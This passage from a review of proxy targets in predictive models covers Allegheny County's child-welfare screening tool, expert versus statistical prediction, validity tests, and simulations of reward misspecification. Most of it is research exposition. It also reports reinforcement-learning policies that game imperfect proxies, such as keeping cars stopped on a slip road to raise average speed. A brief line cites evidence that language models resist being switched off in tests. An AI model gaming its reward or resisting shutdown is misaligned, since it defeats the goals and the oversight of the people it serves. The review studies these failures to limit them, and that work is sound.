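The developers included cancer as a check, since abuse doesn't cause it. They found no strong link between cancer and the scores, and concluded that the tool was identifying only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. Their figures don't fully support that conclusion. Among children who were not Black, the ratio for cancer was higher than the ratio for injuries from abuse, and its 95 per cent confidence interval (1.16 to 2.43) excluded 1. High scores in this group may partly reflect something that makes many kinds of hospital visit more likely. The injury results are still better evidence than the county's placement records alone, but they are weakest for Black children.

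The county has described the target inconsistently. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Another Allegheny County DHS page with the same title refers to the chance of removal from the home. Allegheny County DHS (2024) more exactly refers to safety issues so significant that a judge will order a removal. The difference between harm and removal matters because a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and one judge can order a removal that another would have refused. A parent who read only the first page would not know that the county was predicting removal.

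Critics also object to where the data come from. Virginia Eubanks argues in *Automating Inequality* that such tools oversample the poor, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). The developers removed public benefits records from the second version because the data had changed over time, not because of this objection. That version still used jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records.

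The county defends the tool by citing an ethical review that found it appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports fewer removals after investigations and smaller differences between Black and White children. The county changed other policies at the same time, so we can't attribute these results to the tool alone. If the tool only sent investigators to the children most likely to be removed, we would expect removals per investigation to rise. The fall is therefore probably due in part to other changes, such as different help for families or a greater reluctance to remove children.

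NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The group expects the tool to come under scrutiny if the case isn't settled, but the lawsuit names only people as defendants.

### Overriding the wrong scores

A technical fault let researchers see whether hotline workers could spot a bad score. During the tool's first months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the displayed score sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

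The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its launch, but afterwards they investigated more of those with very high scores and fewer of those with low or moderate ones. For the highest placement scores, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They still investigated only 66 per cent of the cases with this label. When the tool displayed the label by mistake, they investigated 57 per cent.

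The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Of the reports they investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and 15 per cent of the others. So the workers seem to have found families whom the county later judged to need services.

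The workers had information that the faulty score lacked. They heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started later would do as well. Their study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered. It also treats the correctly calculated score as the standard, so it shows that workers caught errors in the calculation, but not whether they could catch errors in the target.

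*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a later study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, which found that decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced this bias by overriding the score. The paper also cites other researchers, who found that workers had received very little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of trying to understand it.

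### The case against relying on experts

The hotline study is encouraging, but a century of research gives reason to be wary of expert prediction. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would break parole. He scored each man by counting how many of 21 facts about him, such as his age and whether he had held a job, were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares Burgess's results with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists.

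| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Neither psychiatrist beat the formula on either measure, although the second matched it on violations. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method made a prediction for everyone.

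In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and about a dozen other comparisons, and concluded that statistical prediction would never be worse than expert judgement for a certain class of problems. Later reviews have largely supported him. In one review of 136 predictions, formulas were clearly more accurate in 46 per cent, experts in less than 6 per cent, and the two were close in the rest. In another, of 48 predictions, formulas did better in 52 per cent and experts in 10 per cent.

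Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from how researchers set up the comparison. The question must have a few possible answers, the expert and the formula must have the same data, and the score must be an average over many cases. Suppose 20 families have identical records and courts later remove children from six of them. For a removal rate q and a forecast p, the average squared error is

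q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The error is lowest when p equals q, so the best forecast for each family is 30 per cent, with an error of 0.21. An expert who has only the records cannot do better, however experienced. If the expert picks ten of these families at random and forecasts a 10 per cent risk for them and 50 per cent for the other ten, the error rises to 0.25.

Now suppose the expert also hears the phone calls, and courts remove children from one of the first ten families and five of the second ten. The expert's error falls to 0.17, which is lower than the formula's. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice things a formula misses. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will expect him to stay at home. Meehl said we should therefore count how often experts are right when they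 claim to have spotted an exception. De-Arteaga and colleagues did something close to this for the hotline workers.

Recht points out that formulas also go out of date as the population changes, and that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. Maintaining a formula carefully is usually a better response to these problems than replacing it with a psychiatrist's intuition.

### Predicting a label and understanding it

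We can learn little from Meehl's result about who should choose the target, because researchers in these comparisons fix the outcome before anyone makes a prediction. A prison psychiatrist may predict parole violations poorly and still know that an officer who visits every week will discover more of them, which no one could learn from Burgess's points. If the county trains a model on violations, it needs this knowledge before training starts, even if it never asks the psychiatrist for a forecast.

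Experts can also be wrong about what a measure means. Heart specialists prescribed drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths, and health insurers treated cost as a standard measure of medical risk. Experienced people in both fields shared the mistaken belief, so a designer who consulted another expert would probably have heard the same thing.

A study of knee pain shows how a label can improve when designers stop copying experts. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade. The model's scores accounted for much more of the racial difference in pain than the grades did.

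This suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grades missed. A model trained on the grades could have matched radiologists perfectly and still missed that damage. Reported pain is an imperfect label too, because people use pain scales differently and a model might pick up clues about who the patient is. It would also be a bad label for other purposes, such as finding tumours that don't hurt yet. Choosing it here required the medical knowledge to suspect that the grades were incomplete, as well as the patients' knowledge of their own knees.

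### Whose knowledge counts?

The people a model affects often know things that professionals don't, but designers may consult others instead. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines Allegheny County's official account of how it involved the public. The county held six meetings specifically about the project, but the outside evaluation lists the people consulted as staff, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The paper argues that these people stood in for the families the county might investigate.

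Judges, hotline workers and parents know different things. A judge knows what evidence justifies a removal, and a hotline worker knows which reports tend to come to nothing. A parent may know that an angry former partner keeps calling the hotline, or how an investigation affects a child even when the county finds no abuse. The official documents describe community meetings about whether the tool would collect new data about families. That is a reasonable concern, but discussing it gives parents no say over whether removal is a good measure of danger.

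Affected people may also question the action that follows from a score, not just the label the model predicts. Allegheny County uses another model, Hello Baby, to offer families early help. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares it with the screening tool to show how risks depend on the task as well as the prediction. A mistaken high score from Hello Baby may lead to an unnecessary offer of help, while one from the screening tool may lead to an investigation. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), a qualitative study with affected people, considers alternatives to prediction.

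Consulting more people doesn't guarantee agreement. Parents who have lost a child to foster care and adults who suffered abuse that nobody investigated may want opposite things from a child welfare hotline. Staff also have an interest in targets that match their existing habits, because those targets make their work easier. Designers can test some of what these groups claim, as the Allegheny team did with hospital records, but they can't use data alone to decide how many needless investigations are justified to keep one child safe.

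### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned teams to choose a target with or without experts. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed all had training or experience in their field, so the study had no comparison group without it. Allegheny County also changed the inputs and the modelling method when it replaced its target. The knee study compared two labels but did not test different ways of choosing a label.

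A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether domain knowledge improves the choice of target. Researchers could give 60 teams the same hospital records and ask each to choose a label for patients who need extra care. Twenty teams would work alone, twenty would consult nurses and doctors, and twenty would consult nurses, doctors and patients. The researchers could then examine a random sample of patients in person to see which teams' labels came closest to the patients' actual needs. They would have to decide beforehand how to measure need, preferably with help from people outside all three groups.

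## Which constraints and tests limit the harm from a poor proxy?

Limiting how far a model can depart from existing practice prevented severe failures in simulations, but it also preserved some of that practice's faults. Tests before deployment can rule out some bad targets, though a model that passes them may still have a bad one. Once a model is in use, people can change the proxy or stop optimising it if they notice in time that results on the real goal are getting worse.

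### Questions to ask before building

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) outline questions for deciding whether a predictive model suits a task at all. They worry that ordinary checklists of what a team must do before release encourage people to deploy by default.

In one of their prompts, the team imagines an oracle who can answer any question about the future and decides what to ask. For a child-welfare hotline, their sample question is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares that ideal outcome with the outcomes in its records.

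| Recorded outcome | Children it covers | How it differs from harm |
|---|---|---|
| Another report to the hotline | All reported children | People report some children who are safe and miss others who are not. They report poorer families and families of colour more often at the same level of risk. |
| Removal from home | Only those whose cases the agency investigated | A child may suffer harm without anyone removing them. |

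Other questions are about what the agency's decision changes. If an investigation leads to services that make a child safer, the records will understate the family's risk, as medical records did for pneumonia patients with asthma.

The team also has to ask whether future cases will resemble past ones. In the sample answers, the records cover 2015 to 2020, but in mid-2019 the state began requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse. Later calls will include cases that nobody would have reported before.

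Somebody who has never worked with a hotline would struggle to answer most of these questions. Experts can get them wrong too, because a measure that looks right may still be bad, as cost was in health care. Coston and colleagues present the questions as a first step and had not yet studied whether they help real teams choose better targets.

### Does the model predict something it shouldn't?

A model can predict its label well and predict something forbidden even better. Coston's 2026 test looks for this in four steps:

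1. Choose an acceptable outcome, such as first-year grades, and a forbidden one, such as race.
2. Using data set aside for the purpose, convert the model's score into a probability of each outcome separately.
3. For each person in a different set of data, calculate the loss on both outcomes. The loss is larger the less probability the model gave to what was true.
4. Test whether losses are reliably larger for the forbidden outcome.

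Suppose a model gives a student an 80 per cent chance of good grades, and she gets them. Its log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is 0.22. If the same score implies a 50 per cent chance that she is a woman, the loss for gender is 0.69. The difference of 0.47 counts in the model's favour. The test's starting assumption is that the model predicts gender, the forbidden outcome, at least as well as it predicts grades. The model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

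Coston tried the test on data about American law students. A simple model used entrance-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The test compared how well the model predicted race and gender, each taken separately, with how well it predicted three acceptable outcomes: first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted best for only 2.4 per cent of students, but failed for race, which it predicted best for 91 per cent. A second model, trained to hide information about race, also failed.

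However, the result for race partly reflects how common each outcome is. In these data, 93 per cent of students were White, so giving every student a 93 per cent chance of being White produces an average loss of only 0.25, without using any information about individual students. For above-median grades, the equivalent prediction is 50 per cent, which produces a loss of 0.69. Step 2 is meant to correct for differences in how common the outcomes are, but it doesn't remove this gap. A model could therefore fail the test without containing any information about race.

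AUC is better evidence here because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The first model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, which is a good reason for concern. The evidence that the second model failed is less convincing, because its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, on data from Broward County, Florida. The acceptable outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being Black. The AUCs were 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. COMPAS failed the test for both age and race, though only narrowly for race (p = 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025).

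A failed test is inconclusive because the sample may be too small to detect a real difference. Coston recommends getting more data and then rethinking the target, and warns against adjusting the model until it happens to pass.

A model that passes the test can still be flawed. COMPAS could predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race, even though re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. The data also include only people who had the opportunity to reoffend, but courts would use the score on people they might detain. Finally, the test covers only the forbidden outcomes that somebody thought of. Britain's welfare department would have to suspect that its model predicts honest mistakes better than fraud before it could test for this.

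### Limits, penalties and extra metrics

Designers who have only an incomplete proxy can restrict how the optimiser uses it. A hard limit rules out some results. For example, the invented broadband company could reject any version of its software that makes more than a tenth of customers ring back within a week. A penalty instead lowers the score for every repeat call, so a version that causes a few can still score well if it saves enough time.

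Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y) shows how much the details of a rule matter. The goal score, x + y, starts at 6 and can reach about 6.64. The table shows where an optimiser that gives most weight to x would end up under different rules.

| Rule | x | y | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise x alone | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Maximise x, but keep y at 2 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximise x, but keep y at 3 or more | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
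| Maximise x, but keep y at 4.2 or more | 0.70 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Count y at a tenth of its true weight | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| Count y at half its true weight | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |

A weight that is wrong by a factor of two does very little harm here, and a sensible minimum works even better. But a minimum of 4.2 is so strict that people end up worse off than at the start.

Someone therefore has to know roughly what level of y is reasonable, or how much of x it is worth. A limit on repeat calls makes sense only if most of them come from unsolved problems. If a storm brings down lines across a region, thousands of customers will ring twice however good the agents are, and the company would reject software that works because it exceeded the limit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the general point that constraints move the difficulty from designing the objective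 to choosing the limits and weights.

Several metrics together can cover more of the goal than one. Neth agrees that this helps, but objects that a set of proxies can still omit whatever nobody can measure. The same objection applies to every rule in the table after the first. Those rules all need a measurement of y, and designers often leave a feature out because they have no measurement of it.

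### Simulated traffic, epidemics and diabetes

It would be unethical to test a bad proxy by letting it guide the response to a real epidemic, so researchers have used simulations. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used simulations of traffic, Covid restrictions and insulin dosing, as well as a video game. They trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to raise a score, and used nine deliberately imperfect scores. They knew the real goal in each simulation because they had defined it.

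In the traffic simulation, the model controlled a few of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The goal was mainly to keep journeys short, and the proxy was average speed. Small models learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger models kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised average speed because the many cars already on the motorway could go faster, but the people in the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

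In the epidemic simulation, the model could tighten or relax restrictions each day. The proxy counted health and the economy but left out political resistance. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this as worse because the public might resist rules when hospitals have few patients. Many doctors would probably call it good policy. Whether the model failed depends on how much weight political resistance deserves, which the simulation can't determine.

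The diabetes simulation is even more open to argument, because an engineer can't find out from the simulator which measure should be the goal. Pan and colleagues made a patient's medical risk the proxy and the cost of treatment the goal, on the grounds that a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest plan. Larger models lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after counting the $1,350 saved on each avoided emergency visit. Laidlaw and colleagues later used a simulation of the same disease with the roles reversed, so that the patient's health was the goal and the proxy put too much weight on saving money on insulin.

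Five of the nine proxies led to worse results on the goal as models became more capable. These included only one of the four that measured the right things with the wrong weights, but three of the four that replaced or left out something important. The fifth was a proxy that measured speed only near the junction. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they fit the arithmetic above, in which a roughly weighted feature was much better than a missing one.

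In four of the five failures, slightly larger models switched to a different strategy and performance on the true goal dropped sharply. A team that tested a small model and extrapolated the trend would have expected no trouble. Checking whether the proxy and goal were correlated would not have revealed the problem either, since the correlation was positive in most of the cases.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable. Each detector did poorly on at least one task. One had an AUC of 0.89 on a traffic task but 0.45 on the epidemic task, which is worse than guessing.

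### Staying close to existing practice

A reference policy can also limit the optimiser while it is still learning. Laidlaw and colleagues call a measure a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the goal across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Average speed qualifies because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally. They call proxy failure reward hacking, and define it as a policy optimised for the proxy doing worse on the goal than the reference policy.

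Cars that wait for ever on a slip road are very rare in normal driving, so the correlation contains almost no information about them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy which avoids such unfamiliar territory can't do too badly:

G ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

G and P are the new policy's improvements over the reference policy on the goal and the proxy, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often it occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs under the reference policy. χ² is the average of these ratios, weighted by how often each combination occurs under the new policy, minus 1.

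Suppose the broadband company's agents used to transfer 10 per cent of calls, and new software raises this to 20 per cent without changing anything else. Then χ² is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.89 − 1, or about 0.11. If r is 0.8, the term under the square root is about 0.04, and its root is 0.2. So if the proxy improves by 0.3 standard deviations, the goal must improve by at least (0.3 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.125.

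Now suppose agents had previously transferred only one call in a thousand. Raising that to 20 per cent makes χ² about 40, and the proxy would have to improve by more than 3.8 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any benefit. If agents had never transferred a call, there would be no guarantee. A company could estimate r before release by surveying a sample of customers whose calls agents had handled in the usual way.

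Chatbot training usually limits departure from the reference policy differently, by penalising changes in the probability of each action in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss gradual harm. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions, but over many doses the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Their own method limits changes in the situations people end up in as well as in the actions, and penalises very unusual cases much more heavily.

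They tested these limits in simulations where they could measure the goal. The table shows the median goal score from five runs (a higher score, or one closer to zero, is better).

| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the usual limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
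| Proxy with a limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the goal itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a limit, all three proxies caused great harm. Either kind of limit prevented most of it, and the new one did better in all three simulations. In a fourth test, with a chatbot, the situations don't depend on earlier actions, so the two limits differed only in the form of the penalty. The new limit scored 16.94 and the standard one 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. The difference between the two limits is smaller than the variation between runs of the standard one.

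These results are for the best strength of each limit, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by trying many and picking the one with the highest goal score. Designers who can't measure the goal couldn't do this. But the paper also found that the new limit worked over a wider range of strengths, so a designer would have a better chance of guessing a reasonable one.

The new limit prevented much more improvement in some tasks than in others. In traffic and diabetes, training with the limit achieved about 84 and 86 per cent, respectively, of the improvement over the reference policy that came from training on the goal itself. In the epidemic, it achieved only 11 per cent. A much better policy existed there, but it was probably too unlike the reference policy for the limit to allow it.

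A model kept close to a reference policy also inherits that policy's faults. Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women, so a model that had to follow their decisions closely would probably have done the same. The definition also compares averages, so a policy can harm a small group and still count as a success if everyone else gains enough. Staying close to existing practice is a good choice when that practice is decent and mistakes do serious harm. It would have been sensible for pneumonia patients with asthma, whom hospitals were already treating well. But it rules out the changes needed in a service that fails most of its users.

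### Changing the proxy during use

A reasonable proxy may become a poor one as conditions change, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens if people can revise it. In one version of their model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off.

Revising the proxy does not by itself guarantee safety, because a careless optimiser could do great damage between two checks. Without other constraints, the only completely safe plan is to switch the optimiser off immediately. The results improve if the optimiser can't change anything the proxy leaves out. The goal can then change only through the features in the proxy, and as long as the proxy values them as the goal does, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in the goal.

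Combining the two ideas leads to the best possible outcome in the model. At each check, the person picks the two features that currently add the most and the least to the goal for the resources they use, and lets the optimiser trade only between them. For example, a call centre's service might have three features, x, y and z, with a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 28 and a goal of x + y + z.

| | Speed (x) | Clear explanations (y) | Working repairs (z) | Goal |
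|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| After trading speed for repairs | 3.32 | 3.00 | 3.32 | 9.64 |
| After trading speed for explanations | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.32 | 9.66 |

Two revisions bring the goal very close to its maximum of 9.67. No single fixed pair of features would have got so close.

Neth objects that the method requires almost everything that proxies are meant to make unnecessary. Any feature might have to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. To know which feature adds most to the goal, they must also measure changes in the goal. They must hold the remaining features constant, including any they can't observe. The proof also relies on the compactness assumption.

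Organisations can still use a rougher version of the idea. Facebook improved its ranking by cutting the weight of the angry emoji to zero, without having to measure everything else that makes a feed healthy.

Neth also considers whether designers could avoid proxies by relying on decision theory. The theory's axioms require consistent preferences. For example, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Anyone who obeys the axioms acts as if maximising some measure of value, without having to write it down. But Neth points out that an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone, because consistent preferences can be terrible. Requiring the system to learn our preferences as well would be no easier than finding a good proxy.

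### Stopping when the goal falls

Neth's most practical suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy, stop as soon as the goal starts to fall, look for a better proxy and begin again. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Neth notes that Karwowski and colleagues proposed a similar method, early stopping, for reinforcement learning.

In the two-feature example, maximising x alone raises the goal from 6 to 6.58, then lowers it to 6.00, 5.17 and finally 4.25. A manager who measures the goal at every step will notice the first fall and can go back to 6.58. If each measurement arrives one step late, the goal will already be at 5.17, below its starting value, when she learns of the first fall. She may not be able to go back if customers have left by then.

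One of Neth's objections is delay, and the advertising experiments at Google and Pandora show how long it can last. Another is that the goal might fall from the start, in which case stopping limits the loss but brings no gain. People may also disagree about whether things are getting worse, especially if the goal depends on factors nobody measures.

People may keep using a poor proxy even when they know they should stop, as Australian officials did with Robodebt. Neth thinks early stopping is a plausible remedy in public policy, but notes that institutions can have legal or other reasons to continue. For AI systems, early stopping also requires that the system let people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist this in tests, though it's unclear how much of the behaviour is role-play.

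### Checking outcomes outside the training data

The most convincing evidence about proxies in deployed models has come from outcomes that the models weren't trained on. Obermeyer's team compared cost predictions with chronic illness, and the developers of Allegheny County's tool compared placement scores with hospital injuries. Coston and colleagues call the Allegheny kind of check predictive validity, which means that a score should also predict other events that ought to follow from the same cause.

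The second outcome should come from a different process, or it may share the first one's faults. Convictions would be a weak check on a model of arrests, because nobody is convicted of a crime without the police identifying a suspect. A victim survey would be better. It also helps to include an outcome that the score should not predict, as the Allegheny team did with cancer, and to take the result seriously if the score does predict it.

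Such a check can work with a small sample. If the broadband company rings 400 randomly chosen customers a week after their calls and 65 per cent say the fault is fixed, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, easily small enough to detect a fall from 90 per cent.

Once agents' pay or the software's training depends on the survey, the survey becomes another target. Agents may start asking customers for a good answer, and the software may favour whatever pleases people for a week. The company would do better to keep the survey separate from pay and training, choose customers for it at random without telling the agents, and sometimes send an engineer to check whether the connection works. These visits are expensive, but a few dozen could show whether customers' answers are still reliable.

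### The option of not building a model

Sometimes the validity questions have no good answer. Coston and colleagues give the example of predicting criminality from photographs of faces. Scientists long ago discredited the idea that a person's features reveal their character, so the task has no plausible basis, and more data or a stricter constraint wouldn't help. Coston and colleagues place their work within a tradition of activists who argue for refusing some technologies. They also regard validity as a condition for fairness, so equal error rates between groups don't make a model fair if it predicts the wrong thing.

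The case for refusal is weaker when the alternative is also bad, because a poor model can still improve on a worse human process. Amsterdam's caseworkers went on making biased decisions after the city abandoned its model, and parole psychiatrists did no better than Burgess's simple points system. To find out whether a model is better, an organisation has to compare it with the human process on the outcome it cares about. Coston and colleagues also ask teams to state exactly what benefit they expect before they start. In their sample answer for the hotline, the benefit is that a model can summarise records that staff don't have time to read. That claim is specific enough to test, and a better search tool might meet the same need.

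An organisation that decides not to use a model can often help people without ranking them, for example by supporting whole schools or sending everyone a cheap reminder.
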